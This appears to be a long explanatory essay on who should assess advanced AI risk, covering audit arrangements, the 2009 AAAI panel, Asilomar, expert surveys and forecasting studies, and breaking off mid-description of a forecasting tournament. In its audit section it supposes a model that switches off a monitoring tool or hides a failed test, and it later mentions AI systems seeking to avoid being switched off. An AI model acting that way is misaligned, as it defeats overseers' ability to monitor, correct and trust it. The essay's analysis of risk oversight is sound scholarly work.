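# Who should judge the risks of advanced AI, and how public debate about them should be organised

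## The questions, and what makes AI risk hard to judge

AI risk assessment estimates how likely artificial intelligence systems are to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Much of the argument about it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and their developers, the companies that train them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. Such harm might come from people who misuse a model, for instance to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend.

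Governments have begun to ask developers to assess the risks of their most capable systems, through the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These mostly leave the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Experts disagree about which available method is best and who should judge the risks. Since 2008, computer scientists, forecasters, international scientific panels, government institutes, nonprofit evaluators, would-be auditors and groups of ordinary citizens have each taken on part of this work.

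### Estimating, accepting and acting

"Who should judge?" combines three questions: who estimates the risk, who decides how much is acceptable, and who may act on the answer, for example by delaying a release or withdrawing a product. Mature industries often give these jobs to different people. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Frontier AI developers largely set their own limits, usually as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to adding safeguards or holding a model back. A developer that tests its own model against its own threshold and then decides whether to release it does all three jobs itself.

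The usual reference for separating the estimate of a risk from the decision about it is an American report on chemicals, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Federal rulings on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances had become bitterly controversial by the early 1980s. Congress wanted to know whether the scientists who estimated such hazards should work apart from the officials who regulated them, and the report was the response. It defines risk assessment as using the available facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Assessors find out whether a substance causes a given illness, how the probability of illness rises with the dose, and how much exposure people have, then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. Risk management is deciding what to do, using that result along with engineering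 data and social, economic and political concerns.

The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct in concept, but it rejected the proposal to house them in separate organisations. Its members reasoned that separating the organisations would not give assessors better data and would make them slower to answer regulators' questions. A comparison of four federal agencies showed no clear advantage for any one arrangement.

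One objection to the distinction is that estimates already contain value judgements, which the committee largely conceded. Scientists may know what a chemical does at high doses when regulators need to know what it does at low ones, so somebody has to choose a mathematical curve to estimate the low-dose effects from the high-dose data. A more cautious curve predicts more cancers from the same data. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies settle them beforehand in written guidelines and explain each choice in every assessment.

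Estimating AI risk requires similar judgements. An evaluation is a test or investigation of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Someone must decide how far the results apply outside test conditions, and which chains of events to model at all. At a workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues convened, the discussion suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound may be good enough for ranking precautions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, where one would want to err on the high side. Whoever chooses between a low and a high estimate is choosing whether to risk understating or overstating the danger, so it matters who makes the estimate even where somebody else sets the limit.

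### Why AI is a hard case

Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, which the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 addressed by breaking a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, assigning a probability to each and combining them. This method works when engineers can list in advance the main ways a machine might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings.

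That leaves expert judgement, but experts are scarce. Estimating how much a model would help someone make a pathogen requires a person who understands both pathogens and AI. Some of the workshop's participants were interested in using language models in place of the missing experts. Jackson and colleagues treat this idea with caution, because the measuring tool would be a product of the same technology it measures.

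The 1983 committee thought that the surest way to improve weak estimates was to get more and better data. Much of the data on AI already exists, but the developers hold it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders know even less about how developers use their models internally, and Ziosi and colleagues say that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. There is good reason for some of this secrecy, since a full account of a model's safeguards could help people who want to break them.

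The evidence also goes out of date quickly. A developer can extend a model's abilities by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and earlier assessments may then no longer describe the system. Participants in the workshop generally thought that assessors should revise their estimates after important events, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates. But careful research takes time, so even well-staffed scientific panels have trouble getting timely evidence.

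Finally, many of the people best placed to judge have a stake in the result. Those with the most hands-on knowledge of frontier models build them for a living. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as typically taking place because a company has opted in, or has commissioned and paid for the work. Rigorous evaluation also needs rare skills and a lot of computing power, so only a few well-resourced organisations can do it. An expert with a stake may still be right, but audiences have reason for doubt, and most cannot check the claims for themselves.

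### What makes scientific advice count

Researchers have studied how audiences deal with that problem. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined how scientific knowledge reaches the people who manage water, farms and fisheries or prepare for El Niño. They found that it must be credible, salient and legitimate to influence decisions. Information is credible if its audience regards it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time for it. It is legitimate if the audience sees the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the interests and views of the people concerned. A judge is therefore credible if people believe them on the facts, and legitimate if people accept them as fair and rightful.

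The team's better-known paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three together. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning people about eruptions, reports that this conclusion drew on more than 30 case studies. The cases came from environmental and development policy, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

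A serious failure on one test can make advice ineffective even if it passes the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they largely ignored it because its questions held little interest for them. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. If decision makers help to frame the questions, the answers become more relevant, but critics may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who keep politicians out protect their credibility but may answer questions nobody asked. Cash and colleagues observe that few people can check technical claims, so audiences judge credibility by who took part, which organisations stood behind the work, and whether interested parties seem to have steered it.

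The best-known attempt to satisfy all three tests is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people have proposed as a model for AI. The IPCC produces scientific assessments, in which appointed experts summarise existing research for governments. It does no research of its own and prescribes no policy, as the Swiss weather service MeteoSwiss explains. Its authors write successive drafts and reply in writing to every comment on the first two. Governments then comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers and meet to approve it line by line. The authors attend to make sure each change is consistent with the full report. Governments do not debate the wording of the long chapters of the full report, but accept them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, according to the IPCC (2024).

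Line-by-line approval is laborious, but De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that it gives member states ownership of the summaries, which people expect to make the reports more legitimate and relevant. Even so, participants in developing countries complained that the early IPCC had too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Working by consensus can also make reports less accurate. The experts at the AI workshop noted that it exposes a body to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that IPCC reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected an AI equivalent to face similar pressure from both developers and states.

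The IPCC also depends on a large published literature. For many questions about a particular AI model there is next to none.

### One question, five judges

One question is whether a model would act against instructions when used inside the company that built it. For example, a developer might have its newest model write code and run experiments, and the model might occasionally switch off a monitoring tool or conceal a failed test. That would be misalignment, and few people outside the company could notice it.

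Auditors classify assessors by their relation to the company being assessed. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines it, the examiner is either a party to a contract with the company, such as a customer checking a purchase, or someone that party hires. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Some people would call a consultant whom the company pays a third party, while others would deny that the consultant provides external oversight at all. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adds that access is a separate dimension. An independent auditor may see internal documents, or may see only what any customer sees and have to treat the product as a black box.

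The developer is the first-party judge, and it can see nearly everything. It has the model, its training records, logs of the model's work on internal tasks and the staff who were there when something went wrong. It also has an interest in an accurate assessment, since its own systems are at risk. But an unfavourable one could delay a product and give competitors an advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the resulting pressure on company safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and the tendency of close-knit groups to dismiss their own doubts.

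A hired tester sees only what the contract allows. Usually the tester can send prompts to the model and read its replies, and sometimes also its intermediate reasoning, which can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer. The tester can stage situations that tempt the model to disobey, but can't tell without the internal logs whether it has disobeyed outside the tests. Deadlines may be very short. The tester also depends on the developer for the fee and any future contract. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many audits described as external, the developer chose the assessor, set the scope and may have been able to veto publication of a bad result. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access close to an employee's, can see far more. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that they too may soften their findings if they rely on the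 developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

A government institute needs no fee from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But a developer may have used a model internally for months before such a test, and an institute with no legal right of access has to stay on good enough terms with the developer to be given access again. It also answers to ministers, who may want the industry to grow.

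A panel that reads published papers needs nobody's permission and can publish what it likes. Its members stake their reputations on the result, and some may hold industry grants or jobs. They would have the developer's published account to work from on this question, along with studies of other models in artificial settings. They could say whether models of this general kind sometimes disobey, but very little about this model in this company.

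Citizens see the public product and the news, and may never learn that the internal version exists. Yet they would bear part of the harm if it went badly wrong, and would share in any benefits the technology brings. So although they are poorly placed to estimate the risk, they have a strong claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable.

Further down this list, access mostly shrinks and independence from the developer mostly grows. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise notes that company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while outside assessors may have no conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Access and independence tend to conflict because the developer controls the evidence. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe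 models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Outsiders who want to see more therefore have to negotiate with the company they are assessing, which can attach conditions.

Ziosi and colleagues collect proposals for other arrangements, including public or pooled funding for audits, lists of auditors from which a regulator assigns them in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. With these measures, the developer would no longer choose the auditor, control the auditor's pay or be able to veto critical findings. But the logs would still be on the developer's computers, and an auditor would need either the developer's consent or a law to read them.

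## Computer scientists judge their own field: the AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, set up a panel to consider where the field might lead in the long run. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, felt that the profession would eventually have to make a statement because more people were voicing worries about intelligent machines. He compared some technologists' ideas to the Rapture in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009).

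The terms of reference, which AAAI still has on its website, required the panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of AI. They mention the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed in 1965 that smart machines might design smarter ones, in an "intelligence explosion". They also mention Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who had predicted a "singularity", when machines more intelligent than people would bring change so fast that the human era would end.

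Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included the prominent AI researchers Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Most worked at universities. Neither Vinge nor anyone from the organisations then warning of catastrophe was a member. AI researchers published most of their important work at the time, so secrecy was not an obstacle.

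Three subgroups discussed their topics by email and phone for several months. Nineteen members then met privately on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In July some of them presented the results to colleagues at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference.

### What the panel concluded

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is the panel's interim report, published that August. The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" had reviewed the literature on the intelligence explosion and on rules for the behaviour of autonomous machines. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control, but members wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and expected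 technical work to clarify how likely the different versions were and what risks they carried.

The same subgroup suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But if researchers had yet to define an intelligence explosion well enough to study its likelihood, they were in a weak position to assure anyone that it was unlikely. The interim report also gives no argument for the low estimate, so readers can rely only on the members' reputations.

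It also does not say how many members disagreed. David McAllester, who chaired this subgroup, seems to have been one of them. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he thought computers could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems. One warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over long periods and then acted against them in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted defensive research to start before one occurred. This subgroup also recommended research on privacy and on systems that could explain their reasoning. The third subgroup discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen damage, and how people are affected by dealing with machines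 that simulate feelings. Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data companies were collecting.

The full report never followed. The interim report was still the only version when a book reprinted it in 2012, and it is the only one on AAAI's page today. The panel did lead to a longer project. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a programme at Stanford University that would appoint a new study panel every five years, with loss of control among its topics. Horvitz wrote that anxieties about loss of control needed an answer even if they were unwarranted, and that research might either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or help to prevent them. He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more than the harms people feared.

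### The earlier meeting at Asilomar

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it is a beautiful place to think, but also for its history. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met there to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. The technique was new, and some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford had publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and those colleagues had largely complied.

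The biologists therefore had a definite decision to make about whether to resume the experiments and under what conditions. They ranked types of experiment by estimated hazard and matched each to a level of containment. They called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such work, issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants.

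The AI panel had no moratorium to lift and no list of hazardous experiments. Nobody could say which research might set off an intelligence explosion, so there was nothing specific to forbid, and AAAI had no power over what companies or universities built. Horvitz and Selman stressed that biologists in 1975 faced urgent and rapid developments, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. In the terms of the previous section, the AI panel could only estimate the risk, while the biologists had also proposed limits and stopped work themselves for a time.

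The biologists too were judging their own field, and the organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and most of the wider ethical questions. The epidemics they feared did not come, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules within a few years. But the biologists had given up research time before asking the public to trust them, which made their judgement easier to believe than that of the AI researchers, who gave up nothing when they offered reassurance.

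### Who counted as an expert

Much of the alarm came from the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was self-taught and wrote mostly on blogs. He argued that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than people, with disastrous results unless its designers had given it the right goals.

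In November 2009 the economist Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky, in the comments on *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, to explain why most academic experts who had considered his main claims rejected them. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of hardly any academics who had considered them. Hanson offered the AAAI panel as an example. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no arguments in its interim report and suspected that the members had exchanged snap judgements, since academics had "every status incentive to dismiss the silly". He wrote that he would pay attention if somebody drew a feedback cycle different from his and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well.

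Hanson thought that world-class AI researchers almost surely knew something about AI's future that Yudkowsky did not, and that it was hubris to call them outsiders. He also asked how a neutral observer should judge the dispute from outward signs alone, such as credentials and effort. The panel had far better credentials, but Yudkowsky had spent years on this question, while the panel had spent some months on it and several other questions. However, he had made his work hard to assess. One commenter said that no academic would read so many blog posts for an argument that belonged in a concise paper.

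People on each side also suspected the other's motives. A commenter suggested that the charity was frightening people to raise money, and that academics were playing down the danger to protect their grants. Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute replied that people who sincerely believed in a large risk would seek work on it, so the fact that they were paid for it proved little. That defence is fair, and it applies equally to the academics.

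The institute did begin to write for academics. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set out its case in the same book that reprinted the panel's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at its lack of a breakthrough. He argued that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that dismissing the scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vinge was milder, and agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important.

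The most thorough outside examination of the institute came from a charity evaluator. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why his organisation, GiveWell, did not recommend donating to it. He had long assumed that other people were better qualified to judge its arguments, but after many conversations he decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings. He had three main ones:

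- Even if 100 highly qualified people had checked a proof that an all-powerful AI's goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. He expected it to be more like Google Maps, a tool that works out options and shows them to a person who then chooses.
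- The institute's scenario required many separate things to be true, including a sudden jump to general intelligence, and he thought this combination very unlikely.

The first objection applies to anyone who claims to have proved an untested system safe. The second is less convincing now that developers sell AI agents that act for their users.

Karnofsky also looked for signs of competence that a non-specialist could check. He found few impressive endorsements and little effort by the institute to test itself against objective standards. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational and to blame disagreement on other people's irrationality. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that either the complaints were correct or the institute had not clearly answered them in writing. Karnofsky still considered reducing extinction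 risks a promising cause. By 2016 he took AI risk much more seriously, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to lead, became one of the field's largest funders.

None of this showed that the academics were better at predicting the future of AI. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, some from as early as the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were spread over many decades, and more than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed. They connected this with psychological research finding that experts do best where they get prompt feedback on their judgements, which people predicting the first human-level AI don't get.

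In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that the study's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the study does not show that AI researchers forecast no better than anyone else. The wide spread of dates is still a reason to distrust any single expert's forecast.

### The two groups meet

In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, written within five years of the 2009 panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

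In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who had been warning about AI. Many who attended then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of others signed too, and the signatories included Horvitz and Selman. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the institute awarded the first grants to 37 projects that summer. Academics could now get money and respect for studying a question that had brought them little of either in 2009.

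The institute held its next conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Participants drew up principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of participants supported. These include avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts have reached no consensus, and placing strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves. The principles differ greatly from the scepticism of 2009, but the organisers had chosen whom to invite, so the vote is weak evidence of what the whole profession believed. Like AAAI, the organisers could not enforce the result.

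### How AI safety produces its own experts

By the 2020s the former outsiders had a field of their own. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study it as an "epistemic culture", a sociologists' term for the way a group of specialists produces and validates knowledge. They trace its core ideas to research on human extinction and to two related movements: effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

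Ahmed and her colleagues argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this field. They examine web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from one of the community's organisations, win an essay prize judged by its members and go on to do research that other members cite. At each step, the people who certify the newcomer's expertise already take the risk seriously. According to an abstract of Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, members have also spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and outsiders need to understand how the culture combines moral convictions with factual claims.

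Explaining how people came to believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Academic AI in 2009 also trained, hired and honoured its own members, and the AAAI's president picked the panel. But academics usually have to persuade reviewers who don't share their particular concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building a separate system, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

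That separation has since narrowed. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from 2026, describes experiments that make speculative dangers observable, for example by stress-testing a model or proving that a particular kind of bad behaviour can occur. Neither group had much evidence of this kind in 2009. The paper also finds researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, including the "AI ethics" researchers who document harms that AI already causes and who also have a claim to be the relevant experts.

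### Are builders the best judges?

The best argument for leaving the judgement to builders is that they know how the technology works. Much of what they know comes from making systems and watching them fail, and never appears in a paper. They can tell when a frightening story depends on something no existing method can do. They may also notice a real danger first, as the biologists did in the 1970s. Mistaken warnings also do harm, and Horvitz worried that premature fear might slow research that would help people. The panel's work on malware, privacy and liability shows what builders can contribute on questions close to what they know.

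However, people who know how to build today's systems don't necessarily know how fast they will improve or what much more capable ones would do. Builders have careers and funding at stake, and people who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to spend their lives developing it. Familiarity can also mislead them. The panel's members had lived through decades of slow progress, and Selman's slides suggest that many researchers changed their minds about the risk once progress sped up. If so, the reassurance of 2009 rested partly on a trend that was about to end. The outsiders' record is also mixed, since much of the Singularity Institute's early theory concerned machines with explicitly programmed goals, while today's leading models learn from huge amounts of data.

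On balance, AI builders deserve considerable deference about how existing systems behave, but much less about systems unlike any they have built. They should have to show their reasoning about those unfamiliar systems, and the 2009 panel did not. It could have published its arguments and invited Yudkowsky or Vinge to criticise them.

Builders also disagree with one another. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, arguing that the field had pursued ever greater intelligence without enough concern for whether the result would benefit humanity. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, argued in 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016) disputed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who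 likened the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading voice on the risk, to Donald Trump. Etzioni and Russell were both eminent computer scientists, so anyone who wanted to defer to the builders would first have had to find out what most of them thought.

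## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments

To find out what most AI researchers think, Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of them four times since 2016. Others have asked smaller groups to discuss and revise their estimates, or have brought AI experts together with people who are good at forecasting generally. The organisers could not show anyone the developers' internal evidence, so participants relied on what they already knew.

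### What the conference authors answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest of these four surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading outlets for AI research, five of them conferences. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. The invitation offered $50 and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept.

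Many questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and her colleagues defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would one day exist, respondents divided a probability of 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which roughly means people losing control of their future for good.

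| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
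| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the second question in the table, the plainest of the direct ones, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Many respondents were both optimistic and concerned. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

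The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, because the broader category includes it. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Limiting the question to the next 100 years did not change the median.

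Wording mattered far more when respondents predicted dates. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and her colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. They also found that people asked to name a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while people asked to name a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

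The largest wording effect appeared among members of the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* describes a study by the institute in which people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

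In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace doubts that a researcher who writes "5 percent" also means something thousands of times smaller. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a round number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and many respondents gave numbers well above 5. Those who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, though one might expect reflection to lower inflated numbers. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers' answers, but people whose answers change so much with the format probably had no settled estimate before they were asked.

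### Who chose to answer

The 5 percent median made headlines in January 2024, and critics soon questioned it, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics often objected that 85 percent of those invited had not taken part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

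Grace has some good evidence that selection bias does not explain the survey's results. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in irritation when extinction came up. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about those effects little or very little, the median was still 5 percent, so worried specialists can't account for that figure. Some bias remains because women, for example, replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. But they made up only about a tenth of the population, which limits the effect.

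That defence exposes a different weakness, which is that many respondents had hardly thought about human extinction before estimating its chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek out the arguments.

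Estimates of extinction risk depend on who is asked. The organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience, who had chosen to attend, nearly the same extinction question that the researchers had answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 percent before the event began.

The median probability that researchers give to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI has stayed low but above zero. It was 5 percent in 2016, when AI Impacts first asked about such outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, in which the median was 2 percent. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

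Opinions about the pace of development may have shifted more. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough sign of change.

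Grace claims only that her surveys disprove something people used to say, that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction. If true, that would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The AAAI panel of 2009 had suggested reassuring the public on behalf of the profession. Whatever most researchers thought then, by 2023 a majority put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 5 percent or more. The surveys measure researchers' opinions, and Grace and her colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special training or record in forecasting.

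### Experts who see one another's answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually over several rounds. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most famous or talks the most.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They judged how likely and severe each harm was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was most responsible for dealing with it. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual.

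This is less alarming than it sounds next to the AI Impacts results, because "catastrophe" means something milder here. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by one of the study's authors, an outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The estimates are also difficult to add up because the 18 risks are not independent. One AI-assisted cyberattack might count as misuse, a security failure and the result of a race between companies. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85 percent. Because of the overlap, the study is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the total.

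The experts placed dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power and sophisticated false information among the most severe risks. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, as MIT Sloan reports. They thought that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, but that the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it, including governments, were the most responsible for reducing the risks. Because of this mismatch, which Saeri and his colleagues call a "responsibility gap", the people who would suffer most from a wrong judgement about AI depend on others to judge the risks and act on that judgement.

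### The tournament

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events such as elections, wars and economic changes within the next year or two. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who popularised the term, had earlier shown that political experts often forecast badly. He and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see what would happen if superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks had to argue with each other.

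From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or extinction risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

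Prizes are easy to design for questions that will have an answer in two years, but nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction in 2100, because everyone would be dead. So the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, which they could score immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they also offered money for persuasive reasons that made other participants more accurate.

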